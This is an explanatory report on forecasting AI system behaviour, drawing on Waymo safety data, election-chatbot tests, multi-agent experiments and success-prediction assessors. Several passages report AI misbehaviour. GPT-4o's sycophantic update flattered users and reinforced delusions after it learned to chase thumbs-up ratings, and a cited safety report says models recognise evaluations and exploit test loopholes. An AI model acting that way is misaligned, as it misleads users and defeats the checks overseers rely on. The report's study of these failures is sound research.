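| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
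| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rate is known exactly. The range for serious injuries is the widest because there were only three such crashes. That count could be slightly low because Waymo classifies these injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

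The improvement varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They had seven with pedestrians instead of 93, and nine with cyclists instead of 65. Rear-end collisions fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The Waymo was probably in front in most of them, since Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

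The latest peer-reviewed comparison (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles and shows a similar pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, notes that the largest reduction in that comparison was also at intersections.

The figure for rear-ending comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% below the human rate. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 60% to 76%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

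### Did the earlier rates hold?

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes looks very stable. It was 80% after 7.1 million miles, 73% after 22 million (Highways News, *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*) and 82% after 170 million. It has stayed at 82% in both updates since.

These figures are cumulative, however, so the percentage would change slowly even if the cars had recently become worse. The first two also aren't directly comparable with the rest, because in October 2024 Waymo broadened its definition of an injury crash and began to adjust the human benchmark for where its cars drive (Waymo, 2025).

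Subtracting one update from the next gives a better test. A forecaster could have applied the crash rates that Waymo reported up to March 2026 to the 50.7 million miles its cars drove from April to June.

| Outcome, April to June 2026 | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 36 | 27 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 15 | 14 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.7 | 0 |

The forecast of injury crashes is too high by a factor of 1.3. Chance could explain this, because a forecast of 36 based on this record is uncertain by about 7 either way. The newer miles may also have been on safer streets. The human benchmark for them works out at about 3.2 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.9 for the earlier miles, though a revision of the benchmark could also have lowered it. A forecaster who knew the new benchmark and assumed the same percentage reduction from it as before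 would have forecast 29.

Waymo's rates also carried over fairly well from one city to another. The combined rate in the other four cities implies about six injury crashes over Atlanta's 8.6 million miles, and there were seven. Across the five cities, Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

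For a new city, Waymo's rate per mile may be a better basis for a forecast than its advantage over human drivers. In San Francisco, it has 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Someone who expected the same reduction in Los Angeles would have forecast 17 injury crashes there, but there were 58. Using San Francisco's rate per mile, they would have forecast 45.

One company's crash rates don't apply to another company's cars. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in early data from San Francisco, although neither company had reported more than about a million driverless miles.

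Waymo also leaves freeways out of the rates because it has driven relatively few miles on them. In May 2026, it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data contained no Waymo crashes in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so a forecaster who looked only at crashes would have had no warning of the problem.

### What the crash rates missed

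Waymo's cars have had about one serious crash per 90 million miles, but nobody could have predicted the motorcyclist's death from that average. The crash types help a little with prediction, since they show that the next injury crash has about an even chance of being a rear-end collision.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal. The school district in Austin counted 19 cases between the start of the school year and late November, some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. In December, the company issued a software recall covering more than 3,000 cars, but the district reported further violations afterwards.

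None of these violations injured anyone, so they didn't affect the injury rate. Even a dangerous fault of this kind might barely change it. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus 50 times in a million miles, illegally passes five of them, and injures a child once in every thousand illegal passes. That would add 0.005 injury crashes per million miles, less than 1% of Waymo's current rate. A forecast of the overall rate could therefore be accurate even if the cars illegally passed one in ten stopped school buses, where the consequences could be terrible.

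The average was no help in predicting the violations, but they became easier to predict after the first few. All the cars ran the same driving software, so someone who knew about the early cases could predict where the next ones would occur, though not which car would be involved.

A single event can stop many driverless cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses. Many Waymos stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were out, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that they can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the replies were delayed.

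A small increase in the share of cars needing help can cause a large delay. Suppose remote workers can answer ten requests a minute. If five arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait, but if 20 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to stop will be stuck for 30 minutes.

Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed this, because the delay depended on how many other cars needed help. Like some chatbot failures, the stalls were correlated, so a forecaster who treated them as independent would have thought so many in one evening practically impossible.

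Most stalls do not appear in crash rates. Waymo's figures include a stopped car only if there is a collision. Hawkins (2026), a journalist at The Verge, reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin and that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Federal crash data rarely include such incidents.

### Better than which drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA objects that this standard is far too low. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change current road safety, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

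The objection reduces Waymo's advantage but is unlikely to eliminate it. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo would still have 64% fewer than they do. Human drivers in newer cars are another possible benchmark, since those cars have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re did in collaboration with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest generation of cars.

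The benchmark also has to account for unreported crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so it divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the estimate is national and may not be accurate for the cities where it operates.

The human benchmark can also be adjusted for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and divide their driving equally between the two. Their average is then 3.5. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, a fair benchmark is 5, because that is how often human drivers would crash with the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment using public traffic data. Those data are annual averages, so the company can't adjust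 for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Its cities also have no appreciable snow, so neither the human nor the Waymo figures can show how the cars would perform in it.

Some of Waymo's miles are safer simply because there is nobody in the car to injure. Waymo responds that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction is 82% for both airbag crashes and injuries, so empty cars probably explain little of the reduction in injuries.

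The San Francisco results are harder to interpret. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Waymo says in its release notes that Californian police data omit many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. But this doesn't explain why IIHS found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles, which is also in California. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles.

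### Who supplies the data?

Companies must report their crashes to the federal regulator, but not how far their cars drive. IIHS had crash reports from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies, but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others don't volunteer their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files reports by comparing the mix of crash types, but this method can't show how often any company's cars crash.

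In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against using crash reports alone to compare companies, because a fleet that drives more has more opportunities to crash. They add that the company running the cars often has both the most complete data and an interest in the result. They don't think this makes Waymo's analysis invalid, but they want transparent methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

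Waymo replies that anyone can reproduce its results from the federal crash reports and the mileage files on its website, and that the regulator can investigate if the reports seem inconsistent. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations and much of the crash data, but they have to trust the company for most of the mileage. The IIHS study has the same limitation, even though its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to include.

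Those judgments matter because companies have had to report very minor incidents. IIHS examined 736 crashes and estimated that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. In June 2025, the regulator stopped requiring reports of some crashes that cause no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage. Waymo has since dropped its comparison of all crashes, including those that only damage property, because no human benchmark follows the same rules. A forecaster who compared total reports from before and after the change could easily mistake a drop caused by the new rules for safer driving.

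## When do forecasts of the overall pattern fail?

Waymo's injury rate was fairly predictable from one quarter to the next, probably because its cars and streets changed little in that time. A chatbot and the ways people use it can change overnight. In most of the cases below, the forecast would have failed even with a larger test.

### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had checked the update before releasing it.

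The model generally did well on automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, who weren't the problem here. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the good test results against these testers' unease and decided to release the model.

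The A/B test may well have been an accurate forecast that users would like the model. But OpenAI had begun using thumbs ratings as a reward in training, and a model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its replies are good for anyone.

Testing the changes one at a time didn't reveal the problem either. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

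OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release tests. It promised to block a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to let some users try certain updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI at least knew that it had changed the model, but outsiders often don't know when a model has changed. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second language model played the user for 20 turns, starting from 14 different openings. In October 2025, they compared their results for GPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's API, with those of an earlier project that had used the same openings in August. In August, harmful behaviour (such as reinforcing delusions) had outweighed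 helpful behaviour (such as pushing back) by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. The results for GPT-4o had hardly changed, which suggests that the reversal didn't come from a difference in how the two teams ran the test.

### Testing something other than the product

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots voters' questions. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the chatbots' October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date. When someone asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional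 district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the website in a separate internal study and found similar results.

Meta had made a similar objection in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that testers judged about half of the election answers from five AI models inaccurate. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. When Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, its public product, most replies directed users to official sources.

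The objection is reasonable in principle. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in October that ChatGPT now included information on deadlines and polling places compiled with election officials. Someone who tested only the underlying model would probably miss this benefit.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the API and through the chat website, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but the gap varied widely and sometimes favoured the website. The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, which it failed much more often on the website. In this test, the model reads two versions of a personal conflict, with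 right and wrong reversed, and fails if it sides with the narrator both times.

The researchers tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulated system prompts for these products. Across the five systems with such prompts, the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature didn't significantly change accuracy. So outsiders can't simply reproduce the website's behaviour through the API, perhaps because the companies sometimes serve a different version of the model on the website, which the researchers couldn't rule out.

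These results give Anthropic's explanation little support, because it requires the API to have done worse than the website, and the API usually did better. They don't refute it either, because Wang and colleagues switched off tools such as web search for Claude and ChatGPT, and those tools could matter a great deal for a question about this year's deadlines. Kirgis and colleagues also found gaps in both directions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 showed more on the website, so a forecaster can't apply a standard correction to API results. The testers' comparison is the most relevant evidence because it concerned Claude itself, but it was an internal study.

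### When people respond to the system

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan, it will charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

Suppose the default rate in a group of borrowers is 10% plus half the rate the bank forecasts. If the bank forecasts 10%, then 15% will default. If it updates its forecast to 15%, then 17.5% will default. After enough rounds the forecast will settle at 20%, which causes exactly 20% to default. But if each extra point in the forecast caused more than one extra point of defaults, the bank's forecasts would fall further below the actual default rate each round.

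Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a case Z. The loss that matters is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is "performatively stable" if no other model would do better on the cases it brings about, as with the bank's forecast of 20%. "Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the distribution of cases changes little enough when the model's parameters change. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

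A stable forecast doesn't always have the best score. In one example, the bias of a coin depends partly on the forecast. A forecast of 72.2% heads comes exactly true and has a Brier score of 0.2006. A forecast of 75% makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so it scores slightly better, at 0.2000, even though only 72.5% of the tosses come up heads.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the theory to models that strongly influence their data. If the data contain what Hardt calls a nonzero stable signal, suitably adjusted retraining converges to the direction of that signal, however large the model's influence.

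OpenAI's deployment simulations estimate a new model's loss on cases from D(old), but after release the cases will come from D(new).

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture as closely as possible by writing instructions for an image generator. Each person had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus. Some used DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. People with the newer model got closer to the picture. But when the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' instructions through DALL-E 3, those instructions produced only 51% of the improvement. The rest came from people writing different instructions once they saw what the newer model could do.

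A replay would therefore have forecast only about half of the gain. Changes in what people asked caused much smaller errors in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, but most ChatGPT users have no bonus to win and no reason to experiment ten times in a row. Their habits can still change over time. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI observed that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier.

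Forecasts can also look wrong because developers act on them. If a simulation predicts that a new model will often delete files without permission, and the developer fixes this before release, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Anyone who scores such forecasts needs to know whether somebody acted on them.

### Agents that influence each other

A forecaster who has tested one agent thoroughly can still be wrong about a group of them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each game, two agents picked at random each chose a name from a list, and both gained 100 points if the names matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five games but didn't know that it belonged to a group. With all four models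 tested, the whole group came to use the same name, and groups of 200 did so about as quickly.

When the only names were Q and M, none of the four models showed a significant preference on its first move, yet the groups favoured one letter over the other. The researchers traced this preference in Llama 3.1.

| Games the agent has played | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
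| One | 48.7% |
| Two | 56.3% |

The first two figures are consistent with an even split, but the third is not, because of how the model reacts to mixed experiences. When an agent had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, it chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. Agents almost always repeat a name that has just succeeded, and M succeeds more often as more agents choose it, so a small imbalance grows until all of them use M.

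The researchers also took groups that had already agreed on a name and added agents that always used the other one. With Llama 3, as few as 2% of the agents (one agent in that group of 48) could overturn a consensus on the less favoured name. With Llama 2, it could take as many as 67%. Results from one model's groups would therefore have been little help in forecasting another's.

Later work shows that group size also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction can amplify a model's biases, create new ones or override its preferences, and that the effect isn't proportional to the number of agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500. As the groups grew, the majority opinion influenced agents about as much as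 before or slightly more, while the agents' own leaning tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore likely to be at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as the groups of 50 in the main experiments.

Groups of agents can still be predictable. *Physics of Agents* (2026) simulated around 10,000 communities of agents that repeatedly revised their opinions, and found varied but structured patterns in how those opinions evolved. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used tests of one agent to forecast what a whole network would do. In its simulations, each of 1,000 agents decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it.

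Baumann and Starnini asked a single agent 200 times whether it would share a post, for every relevant combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of those accounts that had shared it. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The proportion is the same in both cases, so a forecaster who measured only the response to the proportion would be wrong about how far posts spread. With the full measurements, Baumann and Starnini could closely predict how far posts spread. They could also predict how many agents have to share a post at the start before it suddenly spreads widely. In one sparse network, a post about gun rights went from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%.

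These agents had no memory and based their decisions only on the post and two numbers, so the tests could cover everything they responded to. Agents in real use see and remember much more. But the naming game also supports testing single agents, because such a test reveals the bias towards M if the tester gives the agent a history of two games. These tests fail when they leave out what the agent will encounter in a group, such as a queue for a shared resource. Waymo's cars, for example, stalled while waiting for the same remote workers.

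### A steady average that hides a failing group

Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 95,000 questions a month in English and 5,000 in Spanish. The developer then releases an update.

| | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,900 (2%) | 950 (1%) |
| Spanish | 100 (2%) | 1,050 (21%) |
| All | 2,000 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) |

A forecast that 2% of the answers would be wrong is exactly right in both months, even though the chatbot has become ten times less reliable for Spanish speakers.

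The voting test shows how far an average can be from what people experience. Overall, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, but the rate was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Microsoft's Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. If the testers asked each chatbot the same number of questions, the rate for the other four averaged about 7%. The overall rate was therefore too low by a factor of 2.4 for Claude users and too high by a factor of about 2 for users of the other four.

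The same chatbot can also serve some users much better than others. During Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe asked chatbots for voting advice for fictional voters whose views matched particular parties. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90% of tests with a detailed profile of a Tisza voter. It recognised the views of Fidesz voters much more consistently. The researchers found no evidence that this was deliberate, and Tisza's rapid rise after 2024 may have left the party poorly represented in the training data.

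An average over a conversation can also hide a problem. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, when used on ChatGPT's website, referred troubled users to outside help about equally often. But GPT-4o made most of its referrals in the first few turns and fewer as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 made more. Someone who talks for hours would therefore be better off with GPT-5.

Forecasting every group separately is hard. Ten languages, 20 topics and five types of customer make 1,000 possible groups. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 50 of them will appear to have a problem by chance alone. The group that does have a problem may also be defined by something nobody recorded.

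People can also disagree about what it means for a group to do worse. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were more likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for each group. Both findings can be true if the groups reoffend at different rates.

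### What monitoring after release can repair

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness), and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in use, developers would still face the problems described above, because its users could change their habits and its agents could influence each other.

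Vadlamani and colleagues therefore argue that someone should keep checking AI systems after release. They treat this as a statistical problem, in which the monitor continually estimates the risk that a system is violating a stated requirement.

Monitoring did work for GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday users' feedback and internal signals showed that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act quickly because it had an earlier version to return to. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers usually have to fix a released model too quickly to retrain the whole model.

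A monitor takes longer to detect an increase in rare failures than in common ones. In one example, the monitor raises an alarm when the number of failures is three standard errors above what the old rate implies. If the rate has doubled, the monitor has about an even chance of detecting the change once it has checked enough replies that nine failures would be expected at the old rate. That takes 450 replies if the old rate was 2%, but 900,000 if it was 1 in 100,000. To detect a doubling within a group that accounts for 5% of the traffic, the monitor has to check 20 times as many replies overall, unless its operators know which group to sample.

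This calculation also holds only if the monitor can identify failures in the outputs it checks. In real use, the correct answer may arrive late or never, and ratings can't reveal mistakes that users like or don't notice. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may give the reply a thumbs-up and discover the mistake only when it is too late to register.

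## How well can a single success or failure be forecast without looking inside the system?

A voter who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline needs to know whether that particular answer will be right, and they can't learn this in time from monitoring after release. People can forecast single answers from their own experience with a system. Developers can train an assessor on the system's past successes and failures, or ask the system to forecast its own performance. None of these methods requires access to the system's internal state.

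Most such forecasts concern success, meaning whether the answer will be right. A few concern content, such as the third word of the reply.

### People are overconfident about what a model can do

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which players see a question and state the probability that GPT-4 answered it correctly. The 28 questions range from naming the capital of France to finding the best move in noughts and crosses.

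The game scores each forecast by its log loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability the player gave to what happened. Someone who says 50% every time gets a loss of 0.69. On a results page that Carlini published, other players' average loss is above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions, and the average over all questions is about 1.4.

According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, people were marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance in Carlini's game, but most players would have scored better by always answering 50%. Log loss penalises overconfidence severely. A player who is always 99% sure and is right 70% of the time has an average loss of 1.39, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%. The questions were probably harder to forecast than everyday ones, since Carlini asks visitors to suggest questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses.

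Nobody can try a model on every question, so people have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to prompt a change. They collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks, and found they could predict from the text when people would revise their estimates.

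A model that people misjudge can be less useful than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues write the performance that users experience as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of x among the questions people decide to give that model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. If the second model's owner concludes that it is good at all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model's owner, who uses it only for arithmetic, will see no errors.

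Vafa and colleagues used their predictor of people's judgments to compare models of different sizes. Larger models did better on the questions people would give them if mistakes did little harm, but more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse when mistakes were serious, because people became overconfident about them after a short interaction. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Zhou and colleagues, which found that people's forecasts become unreliable as models become more capable, and that a model's success on difficult questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones in the same field.

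These results come from the GPT-4 generation, and Carlini warns that newer models probably behave very differently. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect that the problem persists in newer models. It describes users who get a correct answer to one question and a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one, and who can't tell in advance where the weak spots are. A higher average score wouldn't by itself make the remaining weak spots easier to find. However, the paper presents an economic theory and doesn't measure how well people forecast current models.

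### How an assessor learns when a system fails

An assessor doesn't have to be able to answer the questions itself. Developers can build one in five steps:

1. Give the system several thousand questions with known answers, and record each result as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
2. Describe each question by its features, which are numbers that a program can calculate from the text. Researchers often use an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
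3. Train a predictor to turn the features into a probability of success.
4. Check the forecasts on questions that weren't part of the training.
5. Choose a threshold. Refuse new requests with a forecast below it, or pass them to a person or a better system.

A common predictor is logistic regression, which gives each feature x a weight w:

p̂ = 1/(1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … )))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the forecasts match the recorded results as closely as possible. An assessor for Steady, the imaginary invoice reader that fails only on handwriting, would need just one feature, set to 1 for handwritten invoices and 0 for printed ones, and that feature would have a large negative weight.

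The assessor makes its forecast before the system answers, so refusing an input avoids running the system, and a persuasive but wrong answer can't influence the forecast.

Suppose an assessor sorts 1,000 requests into three groups.

| Forecast of success | Requests | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 |

The system is right 77% of the time if it answers every request, 89% if it refuses the bottom group (leaving 700 requests), and 95% if it refuses the bottom two (leaving 400). An accuracy-rejection curve plots this trade-off. The system's predictably valid region is the share of requests it can accept while staying within a given error limit. Here it is 70% for a 20% error limit and 40% for a 10% limit.

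### Most simple assessors barely beat the average

Pacchiardi and colleagues used these measures in PredictaBoard, which scores a model and its assessor as a pair, so that a model can't score well just by always failing. They took 41 language models' results on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 exam questions, and combined four kinds of text features with three kinds of predictor to make 12 assessors for each model, or 492 pairs in total.

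Most assessors did slightly better or slightly worse than guessing. Only a few did clearly better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. Even the best assessors therefore closed only about 15% of the gap between always forecasting the model's average success rate and forecasting perfectly.

The most accurate model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so an assessor needed little skill to reduce the error rate from 25% to 20% by refusing some of them. At a limit of 10%, the best pairs could accept a much smaller share of the questions, and at limits below 5%, every assessor could accept almost none. Such an assessor might be useful to a company that can tolerate one error in five, but probably not to a hospital.

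The researchers also tested the assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 questions they hadn't been trained on. The pairs could accept fewer of these questions, and the best pairs weren't the same as before. The assessor that does best on familiar questions may therefore be the wrong choice for unfamiliar ones.

The researchers published these assessors as baselines for others to improve on, so the results are a poor guide to how predictable the models would be with better features.

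### Forecasting a new model from 100 questions

Training an assessor takes thousands of results from one model, and the company may retire that model soon afterwards. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, reduce the work by training one generic assessor on results from many older models. It forecasts success on a question from the question's features and the model's successes and failures on 100 chosen reference questions. A developer then has to test a new model on only those 100 questions.

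In their larger experiment, the researchers trained the generic assessor on OpenAI's models up to GPT-3.5 and used it to forecast four versions of GPT-4. An assessor built for a single version needed about 26,000 results from that version. On new questions of the same kinds, the specific assessor always did better than the generic one, but the gap was generally small. Picking the 100 questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods, and adding more questions helped little.

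The method was much less successful on unfamiliar kinds of question. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers held back a whole category, such as arithmetic or cause and effect, and then forecast the results on it. In some of these tests even the specific assessors did poorly, so the small number of reference questions wasn't the main problem. The embeddings may not have captured what makes a question hard for a model, or there may be a limit to how predictable these models are on unfamiliar questions, partly because their results vary from run to run.

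### Rating what each question demands

An embedding represents a question's topic, which may have little to do with its difficulty. For example, "What is 7 × 8?" and a difficult problem in number theory are both about multiplication. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes each question by what answering it requires.

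Each question is rated on 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five are for branches of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle might ask where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It may be at level 4 for understanding other people's minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to get the answer by guessing, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

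In the *Nature* version, published under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) say they chose the levels so that, at level L, a group of 10^L people should have at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer correctly. The group is 100 people at level 2 and 10,000 at level 4.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales, using written instructions with examples for each level. The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions and profiled each model's abilities. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question demands level 4, a forecaster should expect the model to fail and can give the reason, which an assessor based on embeddings does not provide.

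To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a separate assessor for each model rather than simply comparing the two profiles. Each assessor is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, and its only inputs are the question's 19 ratings. The researchers compared it with another random forest that used embeddings and with a small Llama model trained on the text of the questions. The table shows AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The calibration error, in brackets, is the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate.

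| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

To test the assessors on new tasks, the researchers left whole tasks out of the training data. For new benchmarks, they left out whole collections of tasks. The naive forecast gives every question the model's average success rate, so its AUROC is 0.5.

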